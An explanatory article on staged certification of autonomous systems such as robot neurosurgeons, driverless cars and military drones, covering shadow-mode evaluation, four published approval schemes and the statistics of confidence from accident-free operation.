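# Staged certification and shadow-mode evaluation of autonomous systems

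## What it means to approve an autonomous system in stages

Staged certification means approving an autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a drone or a surgical robot, for a limited set of tasks and conditions, then widening or narrowing the approval as evidence comes in. Some proposals pair it with shadow mode, in which the system runs on live inputs and records its decisions, called shadow decisions, without carrying them out. Meanwhile, people or an already approved system stay in charge. The approving body then uses these records to decide what the system being evaluated may do next. The method suits systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly.

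In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a guide to testing military systems, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) use a hypothetical robot neurosurgeon as an example of a system that is hard to test both live and in simulation. The robot would have to diagnose a patient, plan an operation and carry it out, and a failure at any point could do grave harm, so live testing would put patients at risk from the start. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because brains differ in their structure, their blood vessels and the layout of their functions, and the same disease can look quite different in two patients. Millimetres also matter, so a small error in how a simulator models an instrument against tissue could hide a mistake that would kill a real patient. Robots already assist in brain surgery, but a doctor quoted in Mayo Clinic's *Robotic system facilitates complex stereotactic surgeries* warns that patients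 often imagine the robot operating by itself, which it does not.

Driverless cars raise a similar difficulty. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, estimated that road testing alone would take billions of highly varied miles to show even human levels of safety, and would have to be repeated for every new build of the hardware and software. British drivers in 2016 covered about 2.4 million miles for each accident reported to the police, so a test fleet would take a long time to have enough accidents to be informative.

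### The resident and the supervisor

Porter and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, want testers to treat dangerous machines much as hospitals treat neurosurgeons in training. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) starts on lower-risk tasks while an experienced doctor stands ready to step in. Residents may not yet do the harder tasks, but the supervisor may ask what they would do at that point in a live case. As residents show competence, they get less supervision on the easier tasks and try something riskier for the first time under supervision.

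ACGME, the council that accredits American residency programmes, sets out three levels of supervision in its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026). Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is in the room for the key parts or watches live over a link. Under indirect supervision, the doctor is immediately available but isn't watching. Under oversight, the doctor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback. First-year residents must begin under direct supervision. After that, programmes match the level to the resident's ability and the patient's complexity, and they can tighten supervision again for an urgent or risky case.

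Neurosurgeons have also tried dividing their work into tasks that a trainee earns one at a time. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* (van Lieshout, Malzkorn and colleagues, 2022) lists seven activities for surgery on blood vessels, and separates surgery on simple aneurysms (bulges in a weakened artery) from surgery on complex ones. For each activity, a teacher places the trainee on a five-step scale. The trainee first watches without operating, then operates with a supervisor directly involved, then with one on call, then with one at a distance, and finally supervises more junior colleagues. The first step resembles shadow mode, except that a machine in shadow mode also records what it would have done.

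The analogy is imperfect. Residents learn as they work, whereas Porter and colleagues point out that testers can freeze a machine's software and judge the fixed version. This has the advantage that the version approved is the version deployed, but a later change to the software can reopen the question of approval. They also warn that changing one decision process may oblige testers to recheck others that depend on it. *Graded autonomy in medical education* (Halpern and Detsky, 2014), which they cite for the human model, describes how graded autonomy was gradually lost as American rules on residents' hours and supervision changed.

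### What an approval covers

A capability is a kind of task that the system can perform and an authority can approve or withhold separately. Simple aneurysm surgery could be one capability and complex aneurysm surgery another. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the approval holds. Car engineers call it the operational design domain. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, reports that draft United Nations rules would require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. For a surgical robot, the domain could cover kinds of patient and kinds of hospital. The level of supervision is how closely a person watches the system and how readily that person can step in.

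Koopman and colleagues define certification as an authority's legal recognition that a product complies with the requirements. They distinguish it from verification, which checks the system against its specification, and from validation, which checks that the specification itself is complete and accurate. A robot can fully meet its specification and still be unsafe if the specification is incomplete. In Europe, an authority tests and approves a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies this process to the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

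A licence, unlike a product approval, permits a particular person or operator to do a kind of work. Driving requires both an approved car and a licensed driver. Surgery has the same split, as The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) explained. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a new scalpel on the assumption that its user is qualified, and leave the profession to judge the surgeon's skill. This division doesn't work for a robot that is both scalpel and surgeon. One plan at the time was for the agency to check the robot's physical design and for the American Board of Surgery to test its skill, as it would a human candidate's. (Medical boards also use the word "certification" for the credential they give a surgeon.) Under staged certification, an authority approves a product, but it does so task by task and on evidence of competence, which is closer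 to how a profession treats its trainees.

The evidence usually goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported the adoption in June 2026 of the UN's global rules for automated driving, which rely on a safety case. The manufacturer supplies claims, arguments and supporting evidence, and an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews them, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). Shadow decisions can be part of that evidence. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British health service team that ran its AI in shadow mode first and used the findings in preparing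 a safety case.

### Three ways to widen an approval

An approval specifies a capability, an operating domain and a level of supervision, and the authority can extend it along any one of the three. For example, a robot might be approved to treat simple aneurysms in adults while a surgeon stands at the table. The authority could then expand the capability to include complex aneurysms, which are riskier to treat. It could instead expand the operating domain to include children, or relax the supervision by letting the surgeon wait in the next room.

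Each of these moves needs its own evidence. A clean record on adults gives an assessor limited grounds for confidence about children, and a clean record with a surgeon at the table may be partly due to the surgeon. Van Lieshout and colleagues' scheme has seven activities and five levels of supervision, which makes thirty-five combinations before patients are divided into groups. For road vehicles, Koopman and colleagues expect that a larger operating domain will make it slower and more expensive to find everything the vehicle must handle. However, an authority can offset one move with another, for example by allowing a riskier task only if close supervision is restored, as hospitals routinely do with residents.

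There is less agreement on which capability should come first. Porter and colleagues would begin with the least risky one that is still useful. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), on machines that contain large general-purpose AI models, proposes that progress should depend more on what engineers can assure than on what the models can do, and that research should start on assurance tasks with an explicit test of correctness. Applied to the choice of a first capability, that advice could give a different order. A wrong drug dose is dangerous but fairly easy to check, while the tone of a conversation with an anxious patient is usually less dangerous and much harder to score. Ease of checking matters when evaluation relies on shadow decisions, because somebody must judge whether each recorded decision was right, either by a rule fixed in advance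 or by asking experts, and records that nobody can judge are of little use.

Approval can also be narrowed or withdrawn. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals with replacing software components in robots, provides for operators to remove a faulty component at once, send it back to an isolated test environment or to shadow mode, or confine it to lower-risk surroundings.

An autonomous system can be tested in stages without being approved in stages. The guidelines in the University of Oxford's *Key recommendations published in Nature Medicine set out guidelines* cover surgical robots from preclinical development through comparative studies to long-term monitoring. A developer could complete the early stages and still ask for approval of everything the robot does at once.

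### Four practices that people confuse

In the most cautious practice, a human does the job while the system receives the same inputs and records what it would have done. Doctors usually call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* defines it as evaluating a model on new patients in real time while clinicians cannot see its predictions. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which covers 75 studies, reports that the terms vary widely. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats silent evaluation and shadow mode as one stage. Porter and colleagues see a partial parallel on the road in Tesla's "shadow testing".

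Hiding the system's output matters more than what the trial is called. The British radiologists could not see the chest X-ray system's findings, which removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer. If they had seen them, the system would have been an advisory tool, and nobody could have known afterwards what the radiologists would have decided alone.

The recording can also take place while an approved system is in control. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, developed a method in which a virtual automated vehicle receives real sensor inputs but has no connection to the real steering or brakes. A human driver or an earlier automated system can control the real car. *Governed Capability Evolution* runs a candidate component beside the active one on the same live inputs and measures how far apart their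 outputs are at each moment. This catches unexpected changes in behaviour, which is useful after an update. But the measure gives only the size of the difference, so adjudication has to determine whether each version is behaving correctly. A large gap could mean that the new version has a fault or that it has corrected an old one, and two versions that share a mistake could show only a small gap.

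Supervised operation is a separate arrangement in which the system acts and a person either approves each action or watches and can intervene. Some engineers call the driving version "shadow driving", an unfortunate name, since the system controls the car. DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, describes a person in the driver's seat who lets go of the wheel and observes. When that driver takes over, or the system hands back control, engineers record a disengagement. DeKort objects that the practice depends on the observer reacting fast enough to prevent harm, and would prefer that developers rely on proper simulation. That remedy is not available for a robot neurosurgeon, because the simulators are the weak point.

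A limited release puts the system into real use on a small scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers two versions, canary deployment and A/B testing, which sends a fraction of users or cases through the new system and the rest through the old. For most safety-critical network deployments, it recommends using shadow mode first and trying a limited release only once the risk is bounded. A small release limits how many people a bad decision can hurt, but it doesn't protect the people included in it.

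Strictly speaking, only the two recording practices are shadow mode, because they are the only ones in which the system's decisions never affect driving or patient care.

### What the records leave open

Open-loop evaluation scores a system's decisions on recorded situations, which those decisions do not change. If a driving system in shadow mode decides to brake and the human driver does not, the next camera image still comes from a car that kept going.

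Closed-loop evaluation tests a system whose decisions change the situations it faces next. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) compares the stages of testing and explains that a simulator allows this kind of evaluation but has errors in its model of the world, while a supervised field trial also allows it but could cause harm.

Shadow mode involves real traffic and real patients, but it is open-loop, meaning that the system's decisions are recorded without affecting what it encounters next. A system with a long record of sound shadow decisions could still go wrong once its decisions shape the situations it faces. Anyone who wants to widen an approval based on shadow decisions therefore has to ask whether they predict live behaviour.

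Staged approval also requires deciding how much good behaviour is enough. There is no figure to copy from medical training, since van Lieshout and colleagues found that no threshold of competence yet existed for their activities. The new road rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News, but the draft that Sidley examined set no quantitative performance requirement. Manufacturers and assessors must therefore work out how many miles or recorded decisions would be enough to show that a system meets this standard.

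## Proposals for staged approval with recorded decisions

Between 2016 and 2025, researchers and defence officials in the United States published four designs for staged certification. Only the design by Porter and colleagues relies on shadow decisions to justify the next step. The designs are arguments about how approval should work and offer little evidence about how it works in practice.

### A licence for light winds and flat ground

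The oldest proposal is evidence-based licensure, which Tate, Grier and colleagues developed for the US Air Force's research laboratory in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016). It is meant for systems that may keep learning after they enter service. Such a system may respond differently to the same input a month later, so one round of tests before delivery can't show whether it is dependable.

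The model for this proposal is the driving licence. A licensing authority lets a person drive certain vehicles for certain purposes, based on evidence such as a course, a road test and a driving record. Driving a bus or a motorcycle requires a separate licence. The authority claims to have enough assurance for the purpose, not proof that the driver will never crash. A licence for an autonomous system would likewise specify its missions and environments, and how it works with people.

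The assurance comes from dependability cases. Each one is an assurance case for a particular claim about the system's behaviour, and narrower claims support broader ones. For example, engineers might have to show that a drone can detect buildings in flight before they can support the claim that it will not crash into obstacles. Their evidence could include test results, a mathematical proof about part of the software, or a record of how they developed it. A licence requires a collection of these cases, since a drone that avoids buildings could still be easy to hack.

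Tate and colleagues illustrate the stages with a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High wind pushes the drone off its path and spoils its estimate of its own speed, which matters most near trees, buildings and utility poles. An authority could therefore license the drone first for light winds over flat terrain, then separately for heavier winds and for obstructed terrain, but not for both at once. A general licence would come last. Excluding the combination at that stage is sensible because the two hazards make each other worse.

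Flights under the first licence supply evidence for the next one if there is a way to tell whether the drone behaved well. Tate and colleagues call this a normative oracle. In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a program has passed a test. Theirs has three parts, which they compare to an answer key, a grader and a score. For airspeed, the answer key might require the drone to stay within 3% of its target. The grader compares the measured speed with that standard, and the score shows either whether the drone passed or how far it strayed. Some oracles can run automatically, while others consist entirely of expert opinion.

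An oracle can judge an action by its outcome without knowing the best action in advance. As Tate and colleagues point out, it is hard to choose a good path through rough terrain but easy to see that getting stuck is a bad outcome. Judging by outcome only works when the system acts, however. In shadow mode, a robot records a route but doesn't follow it, so adjudicators have to judge the choice itself, which is harder.

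The oracle must also stay independent of the system. Tate and colleagues cite a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software. Engineers made a check on data packet alignment part of the software's own error handling, but they set no new standard for the error handling and didn't monitor it during tests. As a result, they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

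### From reconnaissance to electronic attack

Porter and colleagues call their design "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding". It is meant for systems that are dangerous, hard to simulate and unproven in the real world, and that perform varied tasks requiring different skills. For systems whose safety is merely uncertain, they recommend a simpler approach in which safety software monitors the system during tests and takes control if it enters forbidden conditions, such as flying outside a permitted area.

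Their military example is an autonomous fighter aircraft that can perform several kinds of mission. Developers first train all of its capabilities. Testers then choose the least risky capability that would still be useful, in this case reconnaissance, and test it formally. If the aircraft passes, the authority approves it for reconnaissance only. The armed forces can then start using it without waiting, perhaps for decades, for testers to clear its other capabilities.

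The aircraft then flies reconnaissance missions or takes part in exercises while working out in the background what it would have done with capabilities it is not yet approved to use. If the next candidate is electronic attack on enemy equipment, for example, the aircraft records which targets it would have attacked and the conditions at the time. Evaluators review these shadow decisions much as a senior surgeon judges a resident's answer about a live case. If the decisions are good enough, the authority approves electronic attack under supervision, and a person must authorise each engagement. The process then repeats, with looser supervision of electronic attack or with shadow decisions about a riskier capability.

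This differs from the common practice of adding capabilities as engineers finish them, where an aircraft might enter service for reconnaissance before its attack software is written. Porter and colleagues assume that the attack software already exists in its production form and lacks only approval. Otherwise, the shadow decisions would be evidence only about a prototype. The drawback is that a developer has to pay for the riskiest capabilities before anyone knows whether an authority will approve them.

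Reconnaissance flights may also give the aircraft few occasions to use its attack software. If one flight in fifty passed a legitimate target, five hundred flights would yield only ten such encounters. The other 490 flights would still show whether the aircraft would have attacked things it should leave alone, but they would reveal little about how well it chooses among real targets.

Exercises can provide more targets, but these are usually stand-ins. American forces, for instance, use their own F-35s to play enemy fighters. Porter and colleagues note that if an autonomous fighter took no action against an F-35, testers would struggle to tell whether it had missed a threat or correctly recognised a friend. If one part of the software identifies objects and another decides how to respond, they propose changing the label from "F-35" to an enemy type before it reaches the part that decides.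 This makes the decision easier to judge, but it does not show whether the aircraft would have recognised a real enemy.

### What the system has to record

Human observers can't write down everything an aircraft detects and evaluates during a mission, so the aircraft has to record it. Porter and colleagues want nearly all autonomous military systems to have what they call a built-in infrastructure for recording data. One part, inside the machine, logs its internal states, its decisions and the conditions in which it made them. The other is a secure pipeline that collects, transmits and stores the data. Security matters because an enemy who read the records might infer how the system works, and one who altered them might corrupt the evidence for its approval.

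Early in testing, nobody knows which variables matter, so testers may have to record all of them. Later they can record only a core set, as long as they can add variables again after an accident or an update.

A record of the chosen action is rarely enough to evaluate a system's decision. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, explain that when a machine fails to respond properly, its sensor may have failed, or it may have overlooked an object, misunderstood the situation or picked the wrong response. Each fault needs a different repair. A good decision in shadow mode could also be right for the wrong reason.

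This kind of recording is much easier if the software consists of separate modules, because engineers can log what passes between them. In a single large neural network, it is harder to tell where to record. Testers also need the legal right to inspect the system. Porter and colleagues report that manufacturers' proprietary claims had already made several otherwise transparent systems opaque to testers. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that contracts require design information to be shared, partly so that testers know which components contain AI.

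### Approving pairs of uses and contexts

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that regulators keep a list of permitted pairs of a use and a context, or, in this report's terms, a capability and an operating domain. Delivering parcels by drone in a suburb would be one pair, and delivering them in a city centre another. Regulators would revise the list as they learned more, much as the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses and later for broader ones.

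The evidence comes from three stages of testing. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or another tightly controlled setting, where designers check the software and build a mathematical model of how the system should behave. In transitional testing, they try the system in controlled real-world conditions or very detailed simulations and look for situations in which it fails. Confirmatory testing puts the system into real use within the permitted pairs, under close monitoring that regulators can gradually relax. At this stage, testers also look for cases in which the system works as designed but its users wanted something else. A discovery can send the designers back to an earlier stage.

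The mathematical model can be a Markov decision process, which represents a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It consists of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. In a parametric Markov decision process, some of the probabilities are unknowns. Designers can calculate how well the best policy would do across a range of values for these probabilities before measuring the real ones.

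Bakirtzis and colleagues apply this to a delivery drone that shares an area with a ground robot. They model the area as a grid of street intersections and assume the robot moves at random. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. It loses the connection with probability *p*₁, lands where it is, and stays there until it reconnects, which happens with probability *p*₂. An incident occurs if the grounded drone and the robot are at the same intersection. The drone meets its requirement if it delivers the parcel without an incident, and a computer program finds the policy that makes this most likely.

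At first, the designers know little about either probability, so they might assume that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal. Under that assumption, the best policy succeeds at least about 93% of the time. Bakirtzis and colleagues don't argue that a failure rate of up to about 7% would be acceptable. The assumption also looks doubtful. They justify it by supposing that both probabilities depend on signal strength, but a stronger signal should make disconnections rarer and reconnections quicker, which would move the probabilities in opposite directions. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, under their method the designers return to the model and calculate the chance of success for each combination of the two.

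The results can then set a limit on the operating domain. In the example, regulators might require *p*₁ to be no higher than 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit, but a city might not, because its concrete buildings weaken the signal. The designers could fit a more reliable radio, or somebody could put up more signal towers. The designers could also have the drone land only on rooftops, where the robot can't go. The best policy then succeeds whatever the values of *p*₁ and *p*₂, but the drone may have to wait on a roof for a very long time, so the model would also need to include its battery.

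A regulator would probably want limits on both *p*₁ and *p*₂, because a limit on *p*₁ alone would control how often the drone comes down but not how long it stays down. If *p*₂ is the chance of reconnecting at each step, the average wait is 1/*p*₂ steps. That is two steps when *p*₂ is 0.5 and twenty when it is 0.05, which gives the robot much longer to run into the drone.

In dynamic certification, designers learn from models and from letting the system act under controlled conditions, such as in a large industrial park with little public traffic. They don't use shadow decisions. This approach is reasonable for a parcel drone, but there is no comparable place to test a robot neurosurgeon, which is why Porter and colleagues use recorded decisions instead.

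### Task-based certification in the Defense Department

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a similar approach called task-based certification. Testers break a complex mission into smaller tasks and measure how accurately, quickly and safely the system performs each one in realistic scenarios. They certify the system only for tasks on which it has proved trustworthy enough, and it can earn more certifications later, as human operators do during training. Programmes don't have to follow the guidebook.

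The Department of Defense acknowledges that realistic scenarios and suitable measures take time to develop, and that the testing needs simulators, test sites and experts. It also acknowledges that scoring can be subjective, particularly for complex decisions, and that the method assumes the system will keep gaining capabilities, which some applications may not need.

Two other methods in the guidebook come close to shadow mode. Cognitive instrumentation records a system's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to its decisions, both in tests and in operation. Post-acceptance testing continues to monitor a system after it enters service, because many of the most serious failures are too rare to show up earlier. The sections on these methods and on task-based certification do not recommend recording what a system would have done with a capability it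 is not yet allowed to use. A programme that followed all three sections would have most of the equipment for shadow mode but no instruction to run the unapproved capabilities in the background. The department also warns that instrumentation can produce more data than analysts can handle and may still fail to make an AI component understandable.

It is unclear whether any military programme has adopted Porter and colleagues' full scheme, but officials have shown interest in shadow mode. DefenseScoop reported that Jaret Riddick, then the Pentagon's principal director for autonomy, cited Tesla as an example at a conference, describing one AI that operated the car while another ran in the background for development. Using background decisions to improve software is easier than using them to approve it, because a developer can learn from a flawed record that an authority would have to reject.

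*Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes a funded research project at six American universities that will explore dynamic certification through firefighting on ships and dealing with underwater mines. One aim is to understand how safety guarantees weaken outside the conditions that engineers have tested.

Recent criticism has mostly concerned military testing in general. CNAS warns that technical measures of a system or its modules may not reflect how well the system performs in operations. This warning applies to any scheme that certifies tasks separately. CNAS wants programmes to keep revising their measures with testers and operators. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI.

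### How far the comparison with residents holds

A resident's supervisor can rely on the resident's medical school training and on the ordinary common sense that stops people from doing absurd things. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the armed forces avoid some failures by relying on human training and common sense. When a machine takes over the task, testers have to check for those failures explicitly. A few good answers from a resident are therefore stronger evidence than the same answers from a machine, because the supervisor has better grounds for guessing how the resident would handle a new case.

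Machines with the same design and training are also likely to share the same faults, so a fault that evaluators miss does more damage than one resident's misconception, which endangers a limited number of patients. Sparrow and colleagues warn that such machines might even fail at the same moment across a whole force. But evidence accumulates faster for machines, because shadow decisions from a hundred aircraft with the same frozen software are all evidence about one system, while the records of a hundred residents are fairly weak evidence about the next resident.

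Freezing the software keeps the comparison manageable, as Porter and colleagues intend. Without a freeze, the record soon goes out of date. In a companion volume to their framework, Tate and colleagues expect a system that keeps learning to perform differently than it did when first approved, and they expect most such systems to need continuous certification.

Like residents, machines in shadow mode meet cases that nobody planned for. This is useful because, according to Sparrow and colleagues, there are too many possible combinations of circumstances to test and nobody knows how often each will occur. Shadow mode draws on situations that arose in service, but only while the system was doing its approved job. A fighter on an attack mission would fly to different places and meet different opponents.

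### Whether a new capability disturbs the old ones

Approving a new capability could break one that already works. Testers check for this by repeating earlier tests after a change, which is called regression testing. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, the attack software already runs in the background before approval, but its decisions have no effect on the rest of the aircraft. Once it can act, it may compete with reconnaissance for sensors, power or control of the route.

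Porter and colleagues explain that a new module connected directly to only one component can still affect everything that depends on that component. They propose deciding how much to retest with a risk assessment, which should consider how fragile the system's behaviour is. Testers can investigate fragility by disabling modules or feeding them faulty data and measuring how far performance falls. But Porter and colleagues see "no clear path forward" to regression testing that is thorough, cheap and quick, and doubt that even two of the three are achievable together.

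The testing workload could grow quickly. If every new approval required retesting all the earlier capabilities, a system with seven capabilities would need 28 capability tests for full approval, compared with seven if each were tested only once. Tests of how the capabilities work in combination would be additional.

Tate and colleagues describe the same burden for developers, who must alter the system when requirements change and then license it again, because the change may have undermined the arguments in the existing dependability cases. They would like a theory of how to combine evidence about separate modules, so that engineers could reuse whatever a change had not affected. In 2016, even the safety literature, which was the most advanced, offered few concrete methods for this. They suggest that if a learning system becomes less dependable, it may be possible to return it to the state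 in which it entered service.

### Tasks that people can oversee

Supervised operation depends on a person stepping in before harm is done, and Porter and colleagues accept that this is impossible for some tasks. A busy operator may stop monitoring the machine to keep up with other work. An operator with too little to do gets bored, and people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. In both cases, the operator is present but lacks meaningful control.

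They therefore recommend "extreme skepticism" when a programme proposes human oversight as a late remedy for a weakness in the system. A programme that depends on human control should have to show that this control works. The tests should last long enough for complacency to set in and use crews already experienced with the system, because new operators in a short trial are likely to be unusually alert. Sparrow and colleagues add that some machine decisions may be too fast or too remote for people to oversee.

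Handing control back to a person can be dangerous too. The Department of Defense describes a safety analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the analysts found 50 more safety-critical issues before the flight tests. The team made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between the person and the machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the transition safe might itself have been unsafe.

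Where people can't supervise, automatic safety software could take their place. It would have to recognise unsafe conditions as they arose, and the department calls defining those conditions a significant challenge. If neither people nor software can supervise, an authority has to choose between withholding the capability and letting the system go straight from shadow decisions to unsupervised action.

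### When to widen an approval and when to withdraw it

None of the four schemes specifies a sample size or error rate that would justify the next approval, and their provisions for narrowing an approval are vague.

| Scheme | Are shadow decisions part of the evidence? | What justifies a wider approval? | What leads to a narrower one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based licensure (Tate and colleagues) | They could be, but the scheme doesn't require them | Sufficient confidence in the dependability cases | Failed regression tests, or a growing mismatch with the oracle, which may prompt a recall |
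| Graded autonomy with limited capability fielding (Porter and colleagues) | Yes, they are central | Evaluators' judgement that the recorded decisions are competent | No rule |
| Dynamic certification (Bakirtzis and colleagues) | No | Agreement between the models and the test results | Worse performance or a newly discovered risk |
| Task-based certification (Department of Defense) | Not recommended | Results on measures chosen for each task | No rule for withdrawal, though testers can withhold certification |

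The figures in the delivery-drone example don't fill the gap. The limit of 0.15 restricts where the drone may fly, and the 93% is the output of a model under one assumption. A later paper, *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024), added that regulators should be able to restrict or revoke permissions and that this needs clear thresholds, but it didn't propose any. Tate and colleagues expect developers, testers and users to recognise the first combination of usefulness and dependability that is good enough for service when they see it. That may be enough for people working together on a programme, but an authority would find such a judgement hard to defend after an accident.

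The Department of Defense suggests two ways to arrive at a number. One is to require the machine to match established standards for human operators, where such standards exist and suit the machine's task. The other is to plot failures or incorrect decisions over time and use the trend to predict when the system will be good enough. The department cautions that most such models do not account for changes in the environment. This seriously limits their use in staged certification, because extending an approval to new conditions deliberately changes the environment.

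## How much confidence accident-free operation gives

The simplest evidence an authority can ask for before it widens an approval is a record without accidents. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an unsafe system would have been to have an accident in the same amount of operation. With simple algebra, the authority can use that probability to calculate how many accident-free miles, flights or operations to require.

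### Trials without a failure

Suppose that every trial of a system fails with the same probability, *p*, and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs a run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would survive it at most 5% of the time. In general, for confidence *C*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no greater than 1 − *C*, which gives

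*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so at 95% confidence *n* is about 3/*p*. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand trials, the system needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%.

Trials can easily fail to be independent, especially in shadow mode. A drone that records a decision every second logs 3,600 decisions in an hour, but if it spends that hour over one empty field, they provide far less evidence than 3,600 independent trials.

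Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the classical confidence figure measures how severely a test challenges an unreliable system, not the probability that the system is reliable. If nineteen out of twenty candidate systems were bad, some of those that passed a test at 95% confidence would still be bad.

### From road deaths to aircraft software

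*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

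That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to record about 96 deaths. If the rate were the same as for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

More common harms are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 190 police-reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough for the crash comparison, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the injury comparison. An authority could reasonably ask for both before a wide release. It would still have to guess how crashes relate to deaths, because a machine could have fewer minor crashes than people do but more fatal ones. A commercial fleet can collect miles far faster than a test fleet, but only by exposing the public to the risk being measured.

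Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that some requirements are too strict for any practical test to confirm. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the 1993 paper grew out of demands for a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour in some safety-critical systems. By the formula above, confirming that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Software that failed a hundred times as often as the requirement allows would still have a 99% chance of passing a 100,000-hour test.

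*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes two approaches regulators have taken. Western civil aviation regulators don't ask for statistical proof about software design faults; they accept evidence that developers followed demanding practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks, including statistical tests, though the systems it assesses this way usually have less demanding targets because each is one of several layers of protection. Both approaches rely on knowledge from outside the operating record. Machine learning makes that knowledge harder to get, since engineers cannot check a trained network against its specification as they can ordinary code.

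### Starting from what an assessor can defend

Bayesian inference combines what is known before operation with the evidence from operation itself. The assessor expresses the earlier knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Each safe trial shifts probability towards the lower rates, and the updated distribution is called the posterior. In this approach, "confidence" means the posterior probability that the failure rate is low enough.

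The prior is hard to justify. An engineer may be able to defend 90% confidence that a target has been met, but hardly anyone can defend a full probability distribution over every possible failure rate. Textbooks suggest convenient distributions, but in a 2021 talk, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini objected that this asks engineers "to pretend they know more than they do". When the data contain few or no failures, the shape of the distribution can determine the answer.

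Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that evidence can support, rather than a full prior. It then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the lowest confidence. Confidence under the assessor's full prior, whatever it is, can't be lower than that.

Zhao and colleagues work this out for a car whose developers aimed at a fatality rate *ε*, well below the limit *p* that the authority requires. The assessor believes with probability *θ* that they reached the goal. If no deaths occur, the worst prior puts all of *θ* exactly at the goal and all the remaining doubt just beyond the limit. A much more dangerous car would soon reveal itself, while one barely over the limit is the hardest to catch. After *n* safe miles, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is within the limit is

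*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Here the limit *p* is the human rate, and the goal *ε* is a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts 90% sure that the goal has been met needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, to become 95% confident that the limit has been met. One who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because someone who is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than people is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as people. The 69 million miles raise that confidence from 90% to 95%. The authority would have to accept the initial 90% before any road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation, or from a simple safety monitor that stops the car when something goes wrong and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Strigini conceded in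 his talk that priors strong enough for the extreme targets were not yet commonly believable.

The method is practical for less strict targets. A farm vehicle in a fenced field, for example, might have a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles and a goal of one in 10,000. The same 90% belief then reduces the requirement from 3,000 miles under the classical formula to about 830.

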